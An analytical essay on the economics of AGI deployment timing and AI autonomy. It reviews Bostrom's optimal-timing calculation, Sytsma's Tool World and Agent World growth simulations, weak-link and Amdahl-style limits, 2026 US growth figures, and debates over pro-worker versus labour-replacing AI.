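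These waits are short partly because of how Bostrom chose the death rate. He sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life at a constant rate. But about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5 percent moves many of those deaths into the next few years, and so overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

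A simple example shows how much this matters. Assume that:

- launching AGI today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone
- safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, so that it is 7 percent after ten years
- everyone who survives until a successful launch benefits equally, and only people alive today count

| For every 100 people alive today | Launch now | Wait ten years, 2.5% die each year | Wait ten years, 0.75% die each year |
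|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at the launch | 100 | 78 | 93 |
| Risk at the launch | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Expected number who benefit | 80 | 72 | 86 |

At Bostrom's death rate it is better to launch now, while at the current, lower rate it is better to wait. His formula gives a best wait of about 11 years at the current rate, compared with eight months at his. The true figure would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

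However, the example does not support waiting as long as Aguirre wants. At the same pace of safety research, it would take 29 years to bring the risk below 1 percent. By then, at least a fifth of the people alive today would have died, which is not a small exception to "almost everyone". At best, about 80 in 100 would benefit, no more than if developers launched now with a 20 percent risk.

The pace of safety research matters even more than the death rate. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, it would still be 18 percent after ten years, and only 76 in 100 people would benefit from waiting. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it to help them. He would move fast until that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Aguirre would stop earlier, so they disagree partly about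 how much researchers can learn about making AGI safe while they have only tools to study.

Better tools would also reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines medicine that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. A wait of 50 years might then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now. He doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce deaths so quickly, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. That is a fair objection to Aguirre, but some of the same delays would apply to treatments that a superintelligence invented. Bostrom's models leave out these delays and assume that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

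Individuals can also differ greatly from the average. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year has only a 56 percent chance of benefiting if the launch is ten years away, compared with 80 percent if it happens now. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the very poor to have the most to gain from an early launch. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour a shorter wait, though some of these people might choose a longer one for their grandchildren's sake.

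Häggström objects most strongly to the decision to count only people alive today. If AI kills everyone, future generations will never be born. Someone who gives those generations much weight will care far more about reducing the risk from 20 to 7 percent than about a ten-year delay. That does not necessarily mean waiting until the risk is zero, because a war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

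Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculation settles what to do. In a note above the version he posted for discussion, he says he had also planned to analyse the goal of minimising extinction risk, but set it aside for length. A critic in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still worried that people would cite the calculation as a reason to speed up AI. Häggström shares this concern and calls Bostrom's silence about consent elitist. He doubts that most people would trade a serious risk of death for a chance to live a thousand years, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

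Lack of consent is a strong objection to a company launching on its own authority. Consent also raises a difficulty for Aguirre, because a government that limited AI to tools would be choosing for dying people who might prefer to take the risk.

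## How much economic growth depends on autonomy

Keeping people in charge can cost income as well as time, because they have to do part of every job themselves. Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of this cost. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward the argument in 1967 to show how far extra processors could speed up a program, but it applies to any job that only partly speeds up. If AI takes over a share *p* of a job and does that share *s* times faster than a person, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

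1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose a market study takes an analyst 100 hours, and AI can do all of it except choosing the questions and checking the answers, which take 20 hours. AI that works ten times faster than the analyst cuts the other 80 hours to 8. The study then takes 28 hours, a 3.6-fold gain. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the analyst's 20 hours would remain, so the gain could not exceed fivefold.

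At 28 hours, the analyst's part takes up 71 percent of the time. Halving it would cut the total to 18 hours, a 5.6-fold speedup, which is more than infinitely fast AI could achieve if the analyst's part stayed the same. The basic economic argument for autonomy is that the better AI becomes, the more there is to gain from removing human steps. But software that checks a calculation can shorten the analyst's part and still leave the decision to the analyst. If people needed only 2 percent of the original time instead of 20 percent, the limit on the speedup would be fiftyfold.

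### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, estimates how much difference autonomy makes by comparing two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own at least as well as people do and can copy themselves. Both economies start with the same output, capital, population and technology.

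Tool World produces its output according to the equation

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so 1 percent more capital adds 0.35 percent to output. Agent World adds AI agents to the workforce:

*Y* = *K*^α × [*A* × (*L* + ω*N*)]^(1 − α).

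Here *N* is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that each one equals. Technology improves through research in both worlds:

yearly increase in *A* = λ × *R* × *A*^φ.

*R* is the effective number of researchers, λ is their basic productivity, and φ determines how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. In Tool World, *R* is the number of human researchers multiplied by a fixed boost from their AI tools. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, so *R* is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents, each counting as one or more people.

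The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Each year the economy spends part of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of the 2025 level. Multiplying the stock of hardware by a conversion rate, χ, gives the number of agents. From a "takeoff" year onwards, agents can help to create more agents, and χ rises as hardware gets cheaper:

χ = χ₀ × (price in 2025 / current price)^η.

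If η is 1, halving the price doubles both the number of agents each unit of hardware supports and the amount of hardware the same money buys.

Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Boost from tools to each human researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Human workers that one agent equals in ordinary work (ω) | 1 to 10 |
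| Human researchers that one agent equals in research | 1 to 20 |
| Agents per unit of computing (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Share of GDP saved and invested | 20% to 30% |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Extra agents as hardware gets cheaper (η) | 0.1 to 1 |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The lowest figure for hardware spending is close to what the world already spends on cloud computing, while the highest would resemble wartime mobilisation. The range for χ is wide, but it may still leave out agents that need little computing power. Sytsma estimates that an agent with the computing power of a human brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a day's work. That is about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day (the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ a second). The most favourable value of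 χ is based on 100 petaFLOP-days for each agent, about 400 times as much.

A more serious problem is that the research equation contradicts Sytsma's description of it. Sytsma writes that a positive φ means each new discovery takes more research as knowledge accumulates, but in the equation as printed, a positive φ means that more knowledge increases what each researcher adds in a year. Sytsma sets φ at 0.45, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) draw on the same work for an exponent of −2 in an equation of the same form. They measure knowledge in different units, so the two values are not directly comparable.

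The sign of φ matters most in the fastest-growing runs. Even when φ is 0.45, technology's percentage growth slows as knowledge accumulates. By 2045, technology has roughly quadrupled in the economies where agents do nearly all the research. The same number of researchers would then produce 47 percent of their original growth rate if φ were 0.45, but 13 percent if it were −0.45. If the simulations used the printed equation and Sytsma's verbal description is correct, the simulated growth in Agent World is too fast.

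They probably used the printed equation. Without AI, it gives average technology growth of 1.1 percent a year, the figure Sytsma reports. The opposite sign gives 1.0 percent, which is too close to rule out.

### A few extreme runs

The simulations produced the following results.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | Mean output in 2045, compared with Tool World |
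|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | not given |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

Elsewhere, Sytsma describes Agent World's economy as "nearly four times" or "three times" larger than Tool World's. The table gives a more precise figure of 3.55, but this is a poor guide to a typical run. After twenty years, an economy growing by 4.6 percent a year would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing by 2.0 percent. At the mean growth rate of 5.8 percent, it would still be only 2.1 times as large.

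The average is higher because a few runs grow enormously, with Agent World ending up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World in some of them. A single run that ended 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average of all 1,000 runs, even if the other 999 stayed the same. The average can therefore be 3.55 even if the gain is much smaller in most runs. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because Agent World had too little computing and its agents were not very productive.

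The number of agents per unit of computing had the largest effect on the gap between the worlds, though hardware spending and the agents' research productivity also mattered a lot. To estimate how much growth depends on autonomy, a planner would therefore first need to know how many agents a data centre could run, and the range for that number spans a factor of 1,000.

Sytsma also finds that agents add little to growth until they make up most of the research workforce. When agents were less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improved. When they were 90 percent or more, growth in 2045 was higher in Agent World than in Tool World by at least 15, 25 or 30 percentage points (Sytsma gives different figures in different passages). Sytsma suggests that a country that adopts agents gradually may miss most of the benefits.

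That inference is weaker than it looks. Increasing agents from 10 to 50 percent of researchers raises the number of agents per human researcher from about 0.1 to 1, while going from 50 to 90 percent raises it from 1 to 9. The second step adds nine times as many agents per human researcher, so it naturally has a larger effect. The runs with the most agent researchers also tend to have cheap, plentiful agents in the rest of the economy, which would raise growth even if research stayed the same. The result doesn't show what would happen to a country that chose to keep half of its researchers human.

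### What the gap leaves out

AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in Tool World, largely because Sytsma assumes that tools directly help only researchers. In the model, an accountant or a nurse who works faster with AI adds nothing directly to output, and benefits only when research improves technology for everyone. This leaves out much of what people now use AI for. Suppose that tools let people do half of their work 30 percent faster. By Amdahl's law, they would get 13 percent more done. Over twenty years, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, three times the gain in Tool World.

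Even the estimated gain from research looks low. If AI tools boosted every researcher's output by 50 percent from 2025, the printed equations give a 2045 economy at least 6 percent larger than one without AI, but the table gives 3 percent. The calibration may explain the gap. Sytsma sets research productivity so that the model's growth in 2025 matches actual growth, which already included any help from AI, and this may cancel part of the boost.

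The limit on that boost matters more. In Tool World, AI can never make a researcher more than 1.9 times as productive, however good it becomes by 2045. That limit is reasonable for the narrow, specialised systems that make up Sytsma's Tool World, but it does not fit the general question-answering models that Aguirre would allow, which belong to neither of Sytsma's worlds.

Replacing the limit with a larger boost changes the result a lot. If tools multiplied every researcher's output by ten from 2025, the printed equations would make the 2045 economy at least 2.3 times as large as it would be without AI, or 1.7 times with the opposite sign of φ. That is about as much as agents achieve in the median run. Real research would not speed up tenfold if experiments still took as long as they do now, but the model ignores this delay for both tools and agents, so the comparison is fair within the model.

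Agents also have an advantage in production. Sytsma treats an agent as a perfect substitute for a worker in any job, including physical ones, and counts any robot body as part of the agent. Agent World has no equivalent of the analyst's 20 hours. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI mostly find that it complements workers, and that growth would probably be much lower if this continued. Sytsma also leaves out the costs of unemployment and reorganisation, sets no explicit limit on electricity, and assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend.

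Sytsma makes these assumptions to find an upper limit on what agents could add. The difference of 3.8 percentage points in mean growth therefore includes the benefits of general ability, unlimited copying and the complete replacement of workers, as well as autonomy. Nobody has yet published a similar estimate for general AI that waits for people to decide.

### How much safety would have to be worth

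Even with these assumptions in favour of agents, Sytsma finds that fairly modest benefits of other kinds could justify choosing Tool World. Sytsma first adds up each run's output from 2025 to 2045, discounting later output by 8 percent a year, then works out the guaranteed total that a planner would accept in place of the uncertain one. A more risk-averse planner would accept a lower guarantee, because they would give more weight to the runs in which agents achieve little.

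A planner with little aversion to risk would value Tool World and Agent World equally if Tool World's output were 23 percent higher. For a very cautious planner, it would have to be 10 percent higher. Tool World's discounted output over the whole period is worth about 12 years of 2025 GDP, so these increases equal 2.8 and 1.2 years of GDP. If greater safety, stability or fairness were worth more than that, the planner should prefer Tool World.

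Sytsma considers this a low bar if agents might cause human extinction. The calculation leaves out that danger, but it can easily be added. For the least cautious planner in the study, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of output, a 10 percent chance of losing everything at the start would cancel Agent World's advantage, since 0.9 × √1.23 is almost exactly 1. More cautious planners would accept only a smaller risk. Many of them would accept none, because the formula gives zero output a value of minus infinity for them, which suggests that it was not designed for extinction. The formula also counts only output and gives no separate weight to lives lost.

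The benefits required to justify giving up agents are small partly because the calculation ends in 2045. At an annual discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. When Sytsma assumes that the difference in growth continues indefinitely, the required benefits rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP. Someone who finds the fastest-growing runs credible and cares about people born after 2045 would need a stronger reason to give up agents.

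Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, or 5 percent per month. A very cautious planner is indifferent between the two worlds at a cost of 1.2 years of GDP. At that rate, safety measures would exceed this cost if they delayed agents by more than two years.

But the method counts all growth in Agent World, including growth that would have happened without agents. For an economy that grows 2 percent a year without agents, the same formula gives about 20 percent of GDP. Subtracting this would extend the two years to three. The estimates also vary between runs, from 20 to 380 percent of GDP.

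### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford drop the assumption that agents can replace everyone. In their model, production requires many tasks, and doing a lot of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to lift the patients. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

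[1 / (1 − *s*)]^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. They apply the formula to work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in this work would raise output by only about 19 percent (they round this down to 18). Infinite productivity in software, which is 2 percent of GDP, would raise output by less than 1 percent. These results depend heavily on σ. If it were 0.75, infinite productivity in remote computer work would more than triple output.

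The calculation also keeps the amount of all other work fixed, so it assumes that the people whom machines replace do no other work. Output would rise further if they could take up the remaining work. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes they can, output could rise by up to 50 percent if machines did a third of all work. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain in the first few years might be closer to the calculation's lower figure.

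Jones and Tonetti then model machines that improve through research and take over more tasks as they do. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

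In the slower case, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever or machines eventually take over all of them, because the last tasks matter only once machines do nearly everything else. A society that permanently reserved a few decisions for people would lose very little growth this century if AI followed the historical pattern, but an enormous amount if the whole economy came to resemble the computer industry. But a tool-only policy might well reserve more than 3 percent of tasks, and society would then lose growth sooner.

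Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this standard calculation extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links like that decision. Aguirre wants people to keep making decisions of this kind.

Still, automation is different from autonomy. A task is automated when a machine does it, even if a person starts the machine and decides what to do with the result. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of total factor productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950. Nearly all of those machines worked under human direction. This is good evidence that tools can produce a lot of growth by taking over more tasks, not only by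 speeding up the people who do them.

The size of the effect is less certain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, they may have improved at their tasks only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers improved at theirs, compared with 3.6 points in the main result.

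Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expect growth to depend more on the share of tasks that AI automates than on how much AI improves each task. They warn that energy supply, slow-moving organisations and work that requires a person's presence could keep overall growth modest even if AI improves rapidly. Most of these obstacles would slow agents as well as tools.

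### Research or everything else

Sytsma assumes that all improvement in technology depends on research, so research is central in both worlds. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think most of AI's value will come from outside research. Their argument, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starts from the sources of past growth. American output per hour has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1988. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and about as much to public research, together only a fifth of the total. About half came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment. Better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

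Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would add most to the economy by automating ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. By their estimate, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research. They accept that AI used only to automate all research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think the same AI would be worth more in the rest of the economy.

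They also doubt that AI will automate research before other kinds of work. They judged that AI could do only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks through abstract reasoning alone. Most of the important tasks involve handling samples, running studies or working safely with toxic materials. By the time AI could do the whole job, they argue, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

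If Erdil and Barnett are right, a policy that gave scientists excellent tools but kept AI agents out of offices and shops would give up most of the possible growth, though not necessarily most of what people want from AI. GDP measures what people pay for, and a cure for cancer could be worth far more to patients than it added to GDP. Their critics make this point, and it supports Aguirre's case, since he most wants AI tools for medicine and science.

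Critics also argue that AI companies may automate their own research before other work. The companies understand this research best, pay very high salaries for it and face few rules on automating it. An AI can also be useful in research if it produces ten bad ideas before a valuable one, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in surgery. AI that is better at research might then speed up progress in AI and in the design of the chips it runs on. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power, so better ideas alone would soon stop being enough.

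Mathematical results from 2026 support the critics on one point, since general-purpose models have proved some of the field's most important conjectures while people still do most of the work in shops and care homes. Mathematics needs no laboratory, though, so these results are weak evidence about medical research. Neither side disputes that people could direct much of the work. Erdil and Barnett compare AI that replaces workers with AI that replaces researchers and give much less attention to AI that makes either group far more productive.

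### Forecasts from almost nothing to an explosion

These disagreements lead to widely different forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds published estimates of AI's contribution to growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent a year. The forecasts below measure slightly different things, so they show the overall range more reliably than the exact gap between any two.

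| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.71% higher in total after ten years |
| Sytsma, Tool World | 0.2 percentage points a year more GDP growth |
| OECD | About 0.5 percentage points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 percentage points a year more productivity growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 percentage points a year more productivity growth |
| Sytsma, Agent World (median run) | GDP growth of 4.6% a year |
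| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | GDP growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek, highest scenario | GDP growth of 18% a year |
| Epoch AI | Growth perhaps ten times faster than today, or more |

Korinek's figure for yearly growth is more than 200 times Acemoglu's. AI Frontiers describes the gap as 25-fold because it compares Korinek's rate for one year with Acemoglu's total for ten.

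Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output within the decade. He distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. AI can learn to outperform people at easy tasks, but he expects it to do little more than imitate average human performance at hard ones. As AI takes over the easy tasks, workers move into the hard ones, and overall productivity hardly changes.

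A computer can check whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, so such a proof doesn't refute this, however difficult it was to find. Korinek answers that difficulty is a matter of degree, and that AI will keep mastering harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. Progress since Acemoglu's 2024 estimate supports Korinek about what AI can do, but it has not yet shown how much of the economy will change as a result.

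Autonomy accounts for only some of the gap between forecasts. The OECD's estimate is lower than Goldman Sachs's mainly because the OECD expects regulation, liability and habit to slow the adoption of AI. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool that only advises doctors, and would probably take longer to approve one that treats patients. The highest forecasts do depend on autonomy, because they assume that the research workforce can grow with computing power instead of the number of people. None of the forecasts in the table of growth above 10 percent assumes that people stay involved in every important step.

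### The American economy in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, after 2.2 percent in the second. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) attributes the increase to consumer spending and business investment in AI. Equipment spending grew at a rate of 21.8 percent. The GDP growth is close to the 4.6 percent of a median Agent World, but it covers one quarter rather than twenty years and has other explanations.

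Building a data centre adds to GDP as the work is done, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Part of the increase also came from a change in measurement. The first estimate for the quarter was 3.4 percent. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the government had revised its figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A third estimate is due on 23 December.

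Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI is helping people produce more. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output rose 3.7 percent and hours worked only 0.1 percent. Quarterly figures vary a lot, but productivity was also up 2.1 percent from a year earlier, close to the 2.2 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). The third-quarter figures came out before GDP was revised, so the next estimate may well be higher.

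Productivity at American businesses has grown faster since late 2019, at 2.2 percent a year, with people directing nearly all of the work. The faster growth began before companies used AI widely, but even if AI caused none of it, Sytsma's Tool World looks pessimistic. In that scenario, output grows by 2.0 percent a year and the workforce by about 0.6 percent, so output per worker rises by only 1.4 percent.

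## Replacing workers or extending what they can do

Output per worker can rise while workers receive a smaller share of it. An employer who can get the same work from a machine has less reason to pass the gain on to them, so the case for useful tools is partly about pay and bargaining power.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) traces the problem to the goals AI researchers set themselves. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that a machine would pass if people could not tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks too many engineers and managers have since tried to copy what people already do. He calls this automation, and argues that a machine that copies a worker competes with that worker and pushes wages down. Augmentation lets a worker do something new, as a bulldozer does for a labourer who had only a shovel, and employers will pay more for such a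 worker. He thinks augmentation mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which the median wage grew more than tenfold.

Workers who lose income may also lose the political influence they would need to win it back, which is why Brynjolfsson calls the outcome a trap. In the past, most economically useful knowledge was in people's heads. Companies could not own it, so they had to pay the people who had it and give them some say. Once software contains that knowledge, a single company can own it and copy it at will.

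He also thinks imitating human workers produces less wealth than extending what they can do. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, they would have had much more leisure, but they would still have relied on horse-drawn carts, clay pots and bloodletting. Most of the value in a modern economy comes from goods and services that did not exist in ancient times.

AGI would be the most complete imitation of human abilities, so Brynjolfsson's argument supports stopping short of it. But he wants to remove the incentives that favour automation, not slow AI down. In 2021, for example, the American tax code taxed wages at up to 37 percent and long-term capital gains at no more than 20 percent.

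### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds rather than two, and take most of their examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
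|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Depends |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Depends |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for the people who did it before | Up or down | Depends |
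| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, lighting that senses when a room is occupied | Up | Up | Yes |

Expertise earns a good wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both direct traffic, but guards earn less because almost any adult can learn their job within three days. A faster cable stripper doesn't make an electrician's expertise less scarce. But if it lets electricians install twice as much cable and customers don't want twice as much, the price of the work may fall far enough to lower their pay.

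Fibre optics created work that electricians had to learn, and because nobody had done it before, there were no existing experts whose pay could fall. Acemoglu and colleagues think such new work is the main reason that two centuries of automation have not reduced labour's share of income to almost nothing. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the new jobs did not always go to the people who had lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

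Their main example of pro-worker AI is a tool that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers. Previously, engineers with graduate degrees read a factory's sensor data and requests for help, wrote a report recommending repairs and translated it for the client. A language model trained on those reports now summarises the data, drafts the recommendations and translates them, and the engineer corrects the draft before it goes out. Engineers reportedly finish their reports in half the time. A technician can also send the tool pictures of a faulty machine. It compares them with a large database of equipment and past faults, then suggests what to try, one step at a time.

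There is little evidence that this helps workers. Halving the time a report takes is labour-augmenting, which the table lists as ambiguous, and translating the report is automation. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker because they expect technicians to take on harder repairs. However, they have no data on wages and admit that the tool could increase competition between novices and experienced staff.

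Better evidence comes from a food delivery platform in China. Couriers there have to call customers to get into buildings, so couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tend to work longer hours and stay longer on the platform, began to outperform the others.

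Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a partner than as a replacement, because a replacement has to be right nearly every time. A stethoscope that occasionally misleads a doctor is still worth using, but nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that occasionally failed. This is a good reason to expect tools to arrive first, but AI keeps becoming more reliable, so it is a weaker reason to expect the partnership to last.

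### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that companies underinvest in pro-worker tools, even when the tools would raise productivity. One of their explanations concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a company pays a technician $100,000, the technician could earn $60,000 in another job, and a machine would do the work for $80,000. The company saves $20,000 by buying the machine, but at the expense of the technician, who loses $40,000 by changing jobs. Total output falls because the machine uses $80,000 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $60,000 elsewhere.

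Managers who are in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it. Developers build what their customers ask for, and start-ups often hope to sell to the dominant AI companies or be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats AGI as the field's highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years sees little point in building a better tool for electricians. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves think AGI is distant. That view was easier to defend in February 2026 than it is now, but their advice to prepare for several possible futures doesn't depend on it.

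Their nine policy directions start with health care and education, where American governments have most influence. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so they could reward clinics for giving nurses better tools. The other eight are:

- build up AI expertise inside government
- direct research grants towards AI that works well with people
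- award public money through competitions, as the defence research agency DARPA does
- tax labour and software more equally
- enforce competition law against dominant AI companies
- give workers a say in how employers use AI
- protect workers and artists whose expertise companies use to train models
- loosen the licensing rules that reserve tasks for certain professions

None of these would limit how general or autonomous AI may become. A government could adopt all nine while its companies built AGI.

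### When nurses can do doctors' work

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. A tool that expands what workers can do also makes expertise more common, which lowers its value. Education has the same effect. Literate people lost an advantage when everybody else learned to read, yet hardly anyone would call universal schooling bad for workers. Gans also doubts that economists can predict which tools will create new tasks. He would start with a specific market failure, as economists did with pollution, and he sees little connection between the market failures that Acemoglu and colleagues describe and the policies they recommend.

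Gans had already helped to develop an alternative in *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023), which argues that automating one worker's tasks can extend what other workers can do. Brynjolfsson would worry about an AI that diagnoses illness because it imitates a doctor's central skill, but it might let nurses, pharmacists and paramedics do much more. The United States had about 760,000 doctors and surgeons in 2021, and 3 million registered nurses.

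Their model shows how total pay could rise. Treating a patient takes both diagnosis and care, and only some workers can diagnose. The following figures are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. Take one doctor and two other workers:

- Without AI, the doctor treats ten patients a day at $100 each and can earn up to $1,000. The other two earn $400 each in different jobs.
- With AI, a machine makes the diagnosis. Dividing the job between machine and person wastes 40 percent of everyone's effort, but each of the three can now spend the whole day on care and treat 12 patients.
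- Each worker then brings in $1,200, of which the machine costs $400. If employers compete for staff, each worker earns $800.

The doctor may lose $200 a day while the others gain $400 each, and the total pay of all three rises from $1,800 to $2,400. If all three had been doctors, nobody would have gained from the same machine. It would have left less to share than before, but employers could still have threatened to use it to push the doctors' pay down, a situation known as the Turing Trap.

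The good outcome requires 36 patients a day instead of ten, all at the old price. A region with long waiting lists might well have that many. Where most people already see a doctor when they need one, prices would fall, and some of the gain would go to patients instead of nurses. The nurses also need permission to use the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades.

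Gans is right that "pro-worker" cannot describe the diagnostic tool alone, because the tool's effect depends on the number of untreated patients, the licensing rules and the price of the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this by listing expertise-levelling tools as ambiguous, but they also recommend looser licensing, which would spread such tools. Cheaper care and better jobs for nurses are good reasons for that policy, but the doctor who loses income would not call it pro-worker. The five categories still help identify who is likely to gain and who will object.

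The gains from levelling can also be temporary. London's taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps and ride-hailing apps then opened the trade to almost anyone with a car. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that in the United States, average earnings in the trade fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. The number of drivers rose steeply over the same period. Companies such as Waymo now run taxis without drivers. A diagnostic program that first helps nurses could similarly end up on patients' own phones, where they could use it without a nurse.

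### The case for replacing everyone

Some people reject the aim of protecting work. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *Life after work* for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human labour as soon as possible. They expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to stay alive, but also to make most people far richer, because they could live on investments, rent and government payments instead.

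On this view, the purpose of an economy is to provide what people want, and labour is one of its costs. Children once worked on farms because their families could not afford to let them play or study. Machines made families rich enough to do without their children's earnings, and societies then outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think people may come to see adult labour the same way. AI workers could number in the trillions, while the human workforce grows only over decades, so output could multiply many times.

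Barnett and colleagues compare the result of full automation to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. If full automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, which they consider a very conservative estimate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

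They expect governments to share this wealth because governments already share a good deal. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. Rich people would presumably like to abolish progressive taxes and large welfare programmes, but they haven't managed to.

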